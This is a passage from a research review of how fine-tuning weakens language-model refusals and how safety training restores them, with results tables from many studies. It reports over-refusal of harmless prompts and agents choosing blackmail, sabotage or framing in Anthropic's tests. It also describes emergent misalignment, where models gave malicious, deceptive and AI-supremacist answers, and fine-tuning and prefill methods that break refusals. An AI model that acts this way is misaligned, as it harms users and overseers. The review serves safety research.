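Fraser and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning weakens refusals or whether the effect depends on the content of the training data. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned the same model on its own answers, with five seeds for each data set. The questions and the training process were unchanged, but the harmful-output rates were much lower than after training on the original answers, which in Dolly were written by people. With Dolly's questions, one epoch of training made the model safer, but more training eventually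 made it slightly less safe than it had been at the start.

The mechanics of fine-tuning, such as LoRA, therefore cannot explain most of the damage to this model. Most of it comes from something new in the answers, but the experiment does not show whether that is their subject, their format or the way they begin. A model already assigns a high probability to its own answers, so training on them also changes its weights less than training on new ones. Reinforcement learning may change the weights less too.

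Some data from other sources is also safe. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instruction data and counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful. The rate of harmful answers was 16.0% after training on Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca, but only 0.2% after 50,000 examples from ORCA, a set of explanations written by GPT-4. Training on ORCA also produced the best score for following instructions. Perhaps GPT-4's explanations resemble what a chat model would have written, but Kim and colleagues did not test this. They compared each data set with a set of safety examples and found too little similarity to explain the difference.

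Some examples in a data set weaken refusals more than others. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) attributes this to outliers, examples unlike the rest. A common theory is that their gradients conflict with the ones that maintain refusals. Guo and colleagues tested it by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Training Llama-3.1-8B on these still raised its rate of harmful outputs to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A different way of ranking the examples gave 66.7%. The choice of examples affected the amount of damage, but avoiding the worst ones did not prevent it.

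Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, identify a type of harmless example that is especially risky, namely a request that the model wrongly refuses. Their argument has four steps:

1. The model tends to refuse a harmless request because it looks dangerous.
2. The training data pairs that request with an ordinary, helpful answer, so training pushes the model from refusing to answering.
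3. The model can learn a narrow lesson, that this kind of request is fine, or a broad one, to refuse less.
4. If it learns the broad lesson, it also refuses fewer harmful requests, although it saw none in training.

Researchers tested when training on harmless data weakens a model's refusals in general. They added alarming features to harmless requests so that Llama-3.1-8B would refuse many of them, then trained it on those requests with the original harmless answers. When the features followed a fixed pattern that the model could learn to ignore, it refused 94% of the altered requests before training and answered 5% of AdvBench's harmful requests without a refusal afterwards. When the same features had no fixed pattern, it refused 91% of the altered requests before training and answered 69% of the AdvBench requests afterwards. With no fixed pattern and fewer alarming features, the figures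 were 33% and 11%. Refusals of harmful requests therefore weakened widely only when training required a large change in the model's behavior and there was no fixed pattern it could learn to ignore.

Another test varied only the size of the change. The researchers reworded each of 100 harmless requests in four ways, with the model refusing each version more often than the last. They kept the answer the same across all four versions. A judge then scored the trained model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

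| Harmless requests refused before training | Average harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original wording gave a score of 1.00. The pattern is what the theory predicts, but each result comes from a single training run, and even the highest average score is closer to refusal than to explicit help.

This mechanism probably does not explain most of the rises after ordinary fine-tuning, because ordinary data contains few requests that a model would refuse. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused only 2% of 100 Alpaca examples, even though they were selected for their resemblance to harmful data. The risk seems greater when a developer deliberately trains a model to stop refusing legitimate questions about, say, computer security or medicine.

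### How hard the training pushes

Each training step changes the weights according to

new weights = old weights − η × g

Here g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over a batch of examples, and η is the learning rate. A larger batch averages out more of the differences between individual examples and requires fewer steps per epoch. With 15,000 examples, an epoch takes 938 steps at a batch size of 16 and 59 steps at a batch size of 256.

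Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on Dolly, better settings cut its rate of harmful outputs on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised its score for following instructions from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10. The same approach cut the rate from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a small Phi-3 model.

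The gains were smaller on harder tests. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, Llama's rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. All three models also scored lower on harmless prompts from the same source, Llama by about 6 points and Qwen by about 9, so they may have become safer partly by refusing more requests of all kinds.

Random changes to a model's weights are enough to damage refusals. As Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, refusals disappeared while its usefulness declined only slowly. The noise contained no training examples, so refusals must be more fragile than the model's general abilities, regardless of any further effect from the training data.

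The direction in which the weights change also matters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "danger direction" by training a model on harmful data and subtracting the original weights from the trained ones. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily in that direction. Its safety score at first fell only from about 5 to 4, then dropped sharply to below 1 even though the movement had slowed. This suggests that the model can tolerate some change before its refusals fail. The damage to Llama-2 within ten steps does not show this delay, so the limit may depend on the model and the settings. Harmful and harmless data may also move the weights in some of the same ways for reasons unrelated to harm, such as learning to write in the style of the examples.

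LoRA restricts how much fine-tuning can change a model's weights, and it can delay the weakening of refusals. In Guo and colleagues' tests, training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA left its rate of harmful outputs at 2.4%, compared with 75.4% after training all its weights. With LoRA, the rate reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples.

Gentler training can also mean learning less. *DataRx* (2026) compares two learning rates, one ten times the other, on three models and several tasks. The higher rate damaged safety much more in most cases, but it usually made the models more accurate too. Mistral, the least safe of the three to begin with, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on the trade-off between safety and capability under two main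 strategies for protecting safety during fine-tuning. Such a trade-off is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because poor settings can reduce safety without improving accuracy, and a developer who fixes them may still have to choose between the two.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on flawed answers in one area can also make it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humanity when asked questions that had nothing to do with code.

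The researchers later published the work in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

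Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals after benign training because it can lead a model to give harmful answers to innocent questions. A model with weakened refusals usually produces harmful answers only in response to harmful requests. A test made up entirely of harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

The cause also seems to be different. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original researchers did not see the effect when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. A referee's summary in the *Nature* paper's *Peer Review File* adds that it did not appear when the user had asked for insecure code. General damage from fine-tuning cannot explain the effect, because those models were fine-tuned too. The effect seems to depend on training answers that give bad code to a user who expects good code. But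 the secure-code result does not show that those models still refused harmful requests, since harmless programming data often weakens refusals.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect in larger models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models trained on secure code with versions trained on insecure code. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four families. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the damage varies by question, and that a model's internal activity before training partly predicts which questions it will affect. It remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from code to other subjects, according to Nature Asia.

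### What the explanations predict about repair

Most of the explanations for lost refusals are compatible. The first word of an answer depends on the model's activity just before the answer starts, and Cao and colleagues saw that activity drift for harmful requests. A change in how answers begin may therefore be the same event as a break between recognising harm and refusing it, observed in the model's output rather than its internal activity. The training data affects which way the weights move, and the training settings affect how far.

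Forgetting is the explanation that fits least well. A model that had forgotten what is harmful would need to relearn it, probably from many examples, whereas a few should be enough if only the link between recognizing harm and refusing has broken. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the harmful-output rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 were enough after 5,000. This supports the broken-link explanation, although the repaired model may have reached 0% by refusing too much, which tests of knowledge would not reveal.

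Guo and colleagues also had damaged models begin every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". With no further training, this cut the rate of harmful outputs from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They take this as a sign that the knowledge behind the refusals survived. But a similar opening also made pretrained models look safe, so the drop is weak evidence of how much of the earlier safety training was left.

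If shallow safety training is the problem, developers should teach models to recover after a bad start. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When they then supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Later fine-tuning on benign data also weakened its safety less, though harmful data could still undo the safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

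If the weights have moved too far, moving them partway back should help. Kim and colleagues averaged a fine-tuned model's weights with the originals, and its harmful-output rate fell while its usefulness stayed fairly steady. Cao and colleagues' results suggest a more targeted repair, using the surviving signal at the end of the request to trigger a refusal, but they have not yet tested it.

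## How far does safety fine-tuning lower the rate?

Safety fine-tuning can cut a model's rate of harmful outputs by half or more, and a few hundred examples make a large difference to a model that has had no safety training. But the effect depends heavily on the data and the starting model, and some training meant to make models safer has made them less safe. Many methods also make a model refuse harmless requests or reason less accurately, though newer methods seem to reduce both problems.

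### A few hundred examples

The fall in Gemma-2B's toxic outputs after Google's training doesn't show what safety examples do by themselves, because a finished chat model reflects everything its developer did to it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test of the effect of safety examples. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,000 instruction-following examples from Alpaca, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples mixed in. The safety examples paired hostile requests that people had written to test a chatbot with new replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of them refusals.

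Without safety examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Bianchi and colleagues used a trained scorer to rate the harmfulness of each model's answers from 0 to 4. The average score began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. They estimate that safety examples need to make up about 3% of the training data. A larger LLaMA model and Falcon-7B gave similar results.

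Adding 2,000 safety examples barely changed the model's general abilities. Its score fell from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ and from 79.7% to 79.3% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

However, over-refusal rose sharply. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that look harmful, so the model learned to react to alarming words.

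The effect of safety training also depended on how the examples were phrased. Models trained on safety examples written as questions ("How do I...?") complied with malicious instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained on the same requests written as instructions. The tests included no deliberate attacks, and Bianchi and colleagues expected experts to find ways past the training.

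### Reasoning about a written policy

Example refusals show a model what to do but not why. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches reasoning models the text of safety rules and trains them to apply those rules before they answer. OpenAI used it for its o1 and o3 models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, outline the procedure:

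1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and an instruction to consult the policy.
2. It writes a reasoning trace that applies the policy, followed by an answer.
3. A judge model that can see the policy discards examples with unsafe answers.
4. Developers remove the policy from the prompt and use SFT to train the model to write the same trace and answer from the request alone.
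5. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the policy.

The fourth step makes the model recall the rules from memory, so the developer doesn't have to include long policies with every request. Including them is slow, and the model might overlook the relevant rule.

Other researchers use the same procedure to pass safety reasoning from a strong model (the teacher) to a weaker one (the student). In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) combined seven teachers with six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but didn't reliably produce safer students.

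The students' safety was also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, and many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time. Choosing among several answers can therefore lower the rate further. The student's token probabilities were closer to the original model's in unsafe answers than in safe ones, which suggests that the old behaviour persists after fine-tuning and sometimes overrides the new reasoning.

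Researchers also disagree about how much a model's written reasoning determines whether its answer is safe. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that many poorly aligned reasoning models keep a strong internal tendency to refuse through most of their reasoning, then lose it just before the answer. Sound written reasoning therefore does not guarantee a safe answer.

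### Preferences and rewards

Ordinary SFT trains a model only on good answers, while preference training also uses bad ones. Each preference example contains a request, a better answer and a worse answer, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning on two reasoning models. The study used three published datasets of safety reasoning. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples in which a DeepSeek model reasons from written policies, SafeChain has reasoning from the same model, and R2D-R1 can be used for either SFT or preference training. The table gives the share of risky requests each model refused on AIR-Bench, a test based on regulations and company policies, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems.

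| Safety training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: refused | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 46.3% | 40% | 74.2% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25% | 42.6% | 29% | 67.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41% | 39.6% | 43% | 60.1% |
| Preference training on R2D-R1 | 41% | 41.7% | 55% | 68.3% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 46.9% | 51% | 74.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1's requests | 66% | 49.5% | 58% | 75.2% |

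Qwen3-8B refused 12 percentage points more of the requests after preference training than after SFT on the same data, but the choice of method made no difference for the DeepSeek model. The choice of data mattered more. With SFT, the DeepSeek model refused 59% of requests after training on STAR-1 and 25% after training on SafeChain.

The benefit of a data set also depends on the model trained on it. On another safety test, scored from 0 to 1, STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's score by 0.39 but IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny's by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score, but the DeepSeek model overtook it after training, so a lack of room to improve can't explain the difference. Jia and colleagues think STAR-1 suits DeepSeek models because a DeepSeek model wrote it.

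Reinforcement learning gave the highest refusal rate for both models without lowering their accuracy in mathematics. The apparent gains in accuracy are about one problem in 30 or less, so they mean little. Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain the DeepSeek model was about its next token at words such as "wait" and "but", where a trace often changes direction. After training, this uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.09 on harmful requests, but only from 3.12 to 3.00 on mathematics problems. That would leave less opportunity for the rationalizations that lead reasoning models to comply.

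This comparison favours reinforcement learning, but it has two weaknesses. The SFT models learned from DeepSeek's answers and the reinforcement learning models from a separate scorer, so the gap could reflect the quality of the scorer as well as the method. AIR-Bench counts refusals, and Jia and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that look harmful, so the models that refused more risky requests could also refuse more harmless ones. Even the best-trained models failed to refuse 34% and 42% of the risky requests.

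### Safe completions

The usual choice between helping and refusing works badly when a request could serve a good or a bad purpose. Yuan and colleagues describe two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the other, which was slightly blunter. It had learned to respond according to the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise.

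OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, which it calls safe completions. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one scorer rates the answer's safety s and another rates its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

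r = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer with safe alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. Serious violations earn nothing, however helpful they are. But the formula can still reward small violations, because an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety earns 0.72, more than the general answer.

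Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and otherwise trained them the same way. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to extra failures of low severity. A reward that tolerates small violations might produce such failures.

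People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The first two rows of the table compare the matched versions, and the last two compare commercial models.

| Model | Safety training | Rated unsafe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to o4-mini | Refusals | 13% | 30% |
| Similar to o4-mini | Safe completions | 10% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 15% | 32% |
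| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completions | 10% | 56% |

Comparing the matched versions isolates the effect of the method better than comparing GPT-5 with o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. The change of method lowered the rate of unsafe answers by only 3 percentage points, but it made the answers much more useful. It also cut the share that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, rather than borderline, by a third.

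OpenAI's automatic grader measured a larger gain in helpfulness on malicious requests, of more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply with safety advice 2, so a model trained to add such advice gains a point.

In a separate test on biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A harmful-output rate that counts every failure equally would not show this improvement. However, all these prompts test ordinary use or sensitive subjects, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works against determined attackers.

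Other developers are also training models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of this work, though its own method keeps the refusal and makes it more constructive.

### Training a model on its own refusals

Another way to limit the side effects is to have the model write its own safety examples. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put a short instruction before each harmful request, identifying it as harmful and directing the model to refuse. The model wrote its reasoning and a refusal. It answered harmless requests without the instruction. The researchers discarded any answer that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe and trained the model on the rest with the instruction removed.

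This works only if the model can still recognise harm, as most fine-tuned models seem able to do. The instruction is essential. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling five answers without it and keeping a request only if all five were safe. A request that the model answers safely half the time would pass this test only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so nearly all the requests they kept were ones the model already answered safely. Training on these examples did not improve Qwen3-8B.

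The theory behind the method uses the KL divergence, the measure of how far one model's answer probabilities differ from another's. Let p be the starting model, α the chance that its answer to a request passes the filter, and p⁺ the model's own distribution of answers after the failures are removed. For any distribution r made up only of answers that pass,

KL(r ‖ p) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the smallest change needed to remove unsafe answers. It is 0.02 if 98% of the model's answers to a harmless request pass the filter. The second term is zero when r is the model's own filtered answers and positive for anything else, such as a teacher's answers, so the model's own filtered answers are the smallest change that satisfies the filter. On harmful requests, the added instruction changes the model's answers, so they are not guaranteed to be the closest ones. The formula describes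 only the training examples, not the model's behavior after training on them.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with others on four Qwen3 models and three distilled DeepSeek models. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-8B, and its last column is the average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests. DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse after a short, fixed piece of reasoning.

| Training | HarmBench: harmful | StrongREJECT: harmful | WildJailbreak: harmful | XSTest: over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
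|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 4.5 | 38.4 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 24.4 | 1.9 | 28.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 41.2 | 39.0 | 36.4 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 24.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 78.4 |

ThinkSafe cut the rate of harmful outputs by about three-quarters on HarmBench and about four-fifths on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, with almost no increase in over-refusal. Every method raised this model's accuracy by a similar amount, so that gain probably has little to do with the differences in their safety training.

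These rates may make ThinkSafe look safer than it is, because Llama Guard 3 both selected its training examples and classified the test answers. If the classifier consistently misses some kind of harmful answer, the training data could include answers of that kind, and the test would count them as safe.

ThinkSafe didn't outperform other methods in every test. On the distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, STAR-1 cut the StrongREJECT rate from 54.0% to 3.5%, while ThinkSafe cut it only to 26.5%. But STAR-1 raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 12.0% and lowered reasoning accuracy from 67.7% to 64.5%. ThinkSafe raised over-refusal only to 1.6% and barely changed accuracy.

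Lee and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the smallest Qwen3 model, with the classifier's score as part of the reward. They averaged the over-refusal rate with the harmful-output rates on the three tests. This average fell from 48.2% to 37.0% with reinforcement learning and to 29.7% with ThinkSafe, which took about a seventh of the time. Reasoning accuracy was slightly higher with reinforcement learning (45.7%) than with ThinkSafe (44.0%). These results weaken the case that reinforcement learning is always the best method, but they fit the idea that both methods preserve reasoning because they train a model on text it wrote itself.

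### When safety data makes a model less safe

Fine-tuning on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful outputs on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%. Jia and colleagues also found that SafeChain made this model less safe, using a different test and judge. Lee and colleagues trained seven models on SafeChain, and their StrongREJECT rates ranged from 4% to 82% before training and from 39% to 77% after. All four Qwen3 models became less safe, while all three DeepSeek models became slightly safer. We would expect this if the models were learning to imitate the DeepSeek model that wrote the data. STAR-1 also used a DeepSeek model to write its data, but gave that model written policies and kept only the best 1,000 examples.

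Even training on a safer model's answers can have this effect. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three smaller models on its answers. They tested all four models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The harmful-output rate of o1-mini was 3.1%, lower than that of any model trained on its answers.

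| Model | Measure | Before | After all answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

The rises for Gemma and Qwen persisted when the researchers repeated the training with other seeds, but the rise for Llama could be due to chance. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA gave Gemma a similar rate, and lower learning rates didn't improve safety overall, so poor settings can't fully explain the rises.

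Zhang and colleagues blame the content of the answers. A model judge classified 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a dangerous subject carefully without giving harmful help, for example in a roleplay or a question about controversial history. When they trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. Gemma still became less safe, so boundary answers weren't the only cause.

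This seems to contradict OpenAI's results, since safe completions also teach a model to discuss dangerous subjects carefully. The difference may come from how the models were trained. Zhang and colleagues trained their student models on the teacher's finished answers, without the reasoning behind them, and didn't filter out unsafe answers. OpenAI trained on the reasoning as well, discarded unsafe examples and then scored the model's own attempts. A small model that only copies careful answers may learn to engage with dangerous requests without learning where to stop.

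### Learning the test

Training can also improve a model's results on the test its developers are targeting but change little else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using tests that measured a model's actions rather than harmful text. In each fictional scenario, a model working on its own could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions in 22% of cases.

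The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which cut the rate only to 15%. When they used answers that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. The training resembled the test so closely that the test had become a poorer guide to the model's general behaviour.

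Another data set, less similar to the test, consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. It improved the test result as much as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size, and the model trained on it did better in the broader audits. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

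Refusing a harmful request in a chat is simpler than behaving well as an independent agent, so these figures don't carry over directly. But the same problem can arise with refusals. In Bianchi and colleagues' models, training on questions carried over poorly to instructions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that, after safety training, a distilled DeepSeek model refused every harmful request it could read directly in a long text, but did so less reliably when it had to piece the request together from fragments. A low harmful-output rate is therefore more convincing when the test differs in form from the training data.

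### Can developers avoid the costs?

Estimates of over-refusal conflict even for the same model and method. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that training a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on STAR-1 raised its over-refusal rate on XSTest from 1.6% to 36.4%. The rate reached 41.2% with SafePath, which trains a model to begin its reasoning with a reminder about safety. Lee and colleagues report rates of 2.4% with STAR-1 and 0.0% with SafePath for the same model.

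The most likely explanation is that Lee and colleagues' versions had learned less. They used LoRA for every method, and STAR-1 lowered this model's HarmBench rate only from 57.0% to 53.0%. In Jia and colleagues' tests, by contrast, STAR-1 more than doubled the model's refusals of risky requests. Weak training would make both the benefit and the drawback look smaller, and ThinkSafe look better by comparison. Differences in the judges or prompt format could also have contributed.

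ThinkSafe's result for Qwen3-8B is still good evidence that a large fall in harmful outputs can come without much over-refusal, at least on XSTest. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) addresses the cause of over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues suspected. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that reverse the intention, so that the model can't rely on alarming words. It reports less over-refusal across three sets of harmless prompts, with reasoning ability preserved.

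Models seem to lose reasoning accuracy less from learning to refuse than from imitating another model. In Pathmanathan and Huang's tests, a 14-billion-parameter model lost about half its score on general knowledge and mathematics after safety training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy can also fall when the two models are similar in size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when Lee and colleagues trained it on safety data from a DeepSeek model, but only half a point when it learned from its own answers.

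Imitating another model's answers doesn't always lower scores. Bianchi and colleagues' models copied GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals and kept their scores, but those refusals were short, and the models learned them alongside 20,000 ordinary instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained only on answers to harmful prompts, and their models lost between 4 and 9 points on GSM8K even when every answer was a simple refusal. Mixing in ordinary tasks may therefore protect accuracy when a developer has to use another model's answers.

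## Can refusals be kept through later fine-tuning?

Someone who fine-tunes a safe model can keep most of its refusals. The most effective method so far, and one of the simplest, is to mix safety examples into the new training data, but the model may then refuse many more harmless requests. Restricting how the weights change, removing risky training examples and changing the prompt can also help, but the results vary more and some of these methods reduce accuracy.

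### Mixing in safety examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of using safety examples. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to complete computer code, then to summarise German news, and then to answer science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they added the same 500 safety examples to each. Of these 500, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that resembled an attack with a helpful answer.

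In replay, the model learns to reproduce these refusals and helpful answers. In imitation, usually called distillation, it learns to give each possible next token the same score as the original model did. The full training loss is

L = task loss + β × replay loss + α × imitation loss

The task and replay losses are the usual −log p, averaged over tokens. The imitation loss is the average squared difference between the new model's scores and the original's on the extra examples. Setting α or β to 0 turns the corresponding method off, and setting it to 1 turns it on.

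The table gives average percentages for three task orders. The harmful-output rate comes from 240 direct requests in HarmBench, and the over-refusal rate from 500 harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard that were designed to look harmful.

| Training | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
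| Tasks and imitation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Tasks and replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Tasks, replay and imitation | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on the tasks alone made both models refuse fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless. Imitation returned them close to their original refusal rates, but Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Replay made Mistral far safer than the original, but it also refused two-thirds of the harmless prompts. Llama already refused most of those harmless prompts, so replay's effect on its over-refusal is easier to see on XSTest, where the rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

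Imitation therefore suits a developer who is happy with the original model's refusals, and replay suits one who needs a much lower harmful-output rate and can tolerate more over-refusal. Neither method noticeably lowered task scores. Mistral's code score, for example, stayed between 53 and 54 out of 100 in all four kinds of training. A developer who checked only task scores would not have noticed the extra refusals.

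A different mix of examples reduces over-refusal somewhat. In two task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used replay and imitation together on Mistral with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 to 15 points, while the harmful-output rate rose by 1 to 6 points. The style of the examples may matter too. The harmful requests were blunt and the harmless ones looked like elaborate attacks, so the examples included few blunt requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Adding some might reduce over-refusal further, but nobody has tested this on these models.

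Measuring a model's internal activity is not a reliable substitute for testing its answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the refusal direction, which is the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests. In Mistral, imitation left this direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.98 to the original, where 1 means identical. Replay reduced the similarity to 0.72 and training on the tasks alone reduced it to 0.74, although replay made the model much safer and training on the tasks alone made it less safe. In Llama, deleting the direction removed 71% of refusals after imitation but only 6% after replay, so replay may have taught the model to refuse through a different internal mechanism.

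### How few examples are enough?

Adding a few safety examples to reasoning training can prevent most of the damage to refusals. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen chat model, adding 50 of STAR-1's safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples. The retrained model's harmful-output rate on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the safety examples, and its accuracy in mathematics and science did not fall. The same method cut a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%. These results fit the idea that reasoning training weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing.

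The protection was weaker against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, the rate of harmful outputs was still 19.7% for the Qwen model and 24.6% for the Llama model. A model trained on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples had a rate of 21.4%, so more examples of the same kind barely helped. Yong and Bach conclude that the safety data should include disguised requests as well as blunt ones. These tests contain only harmful requests, so they cannot show whether the models began to refuse harmless ones.

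An older experiment shows the same weakness after ordinary task training. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without 2,483 safety examples. They tested it on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 blunt harmful requests from four categories that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer. They also wrote GSM-Danger, a set of 100 prompts that begin like a mathematics problem and end with a harmful request.

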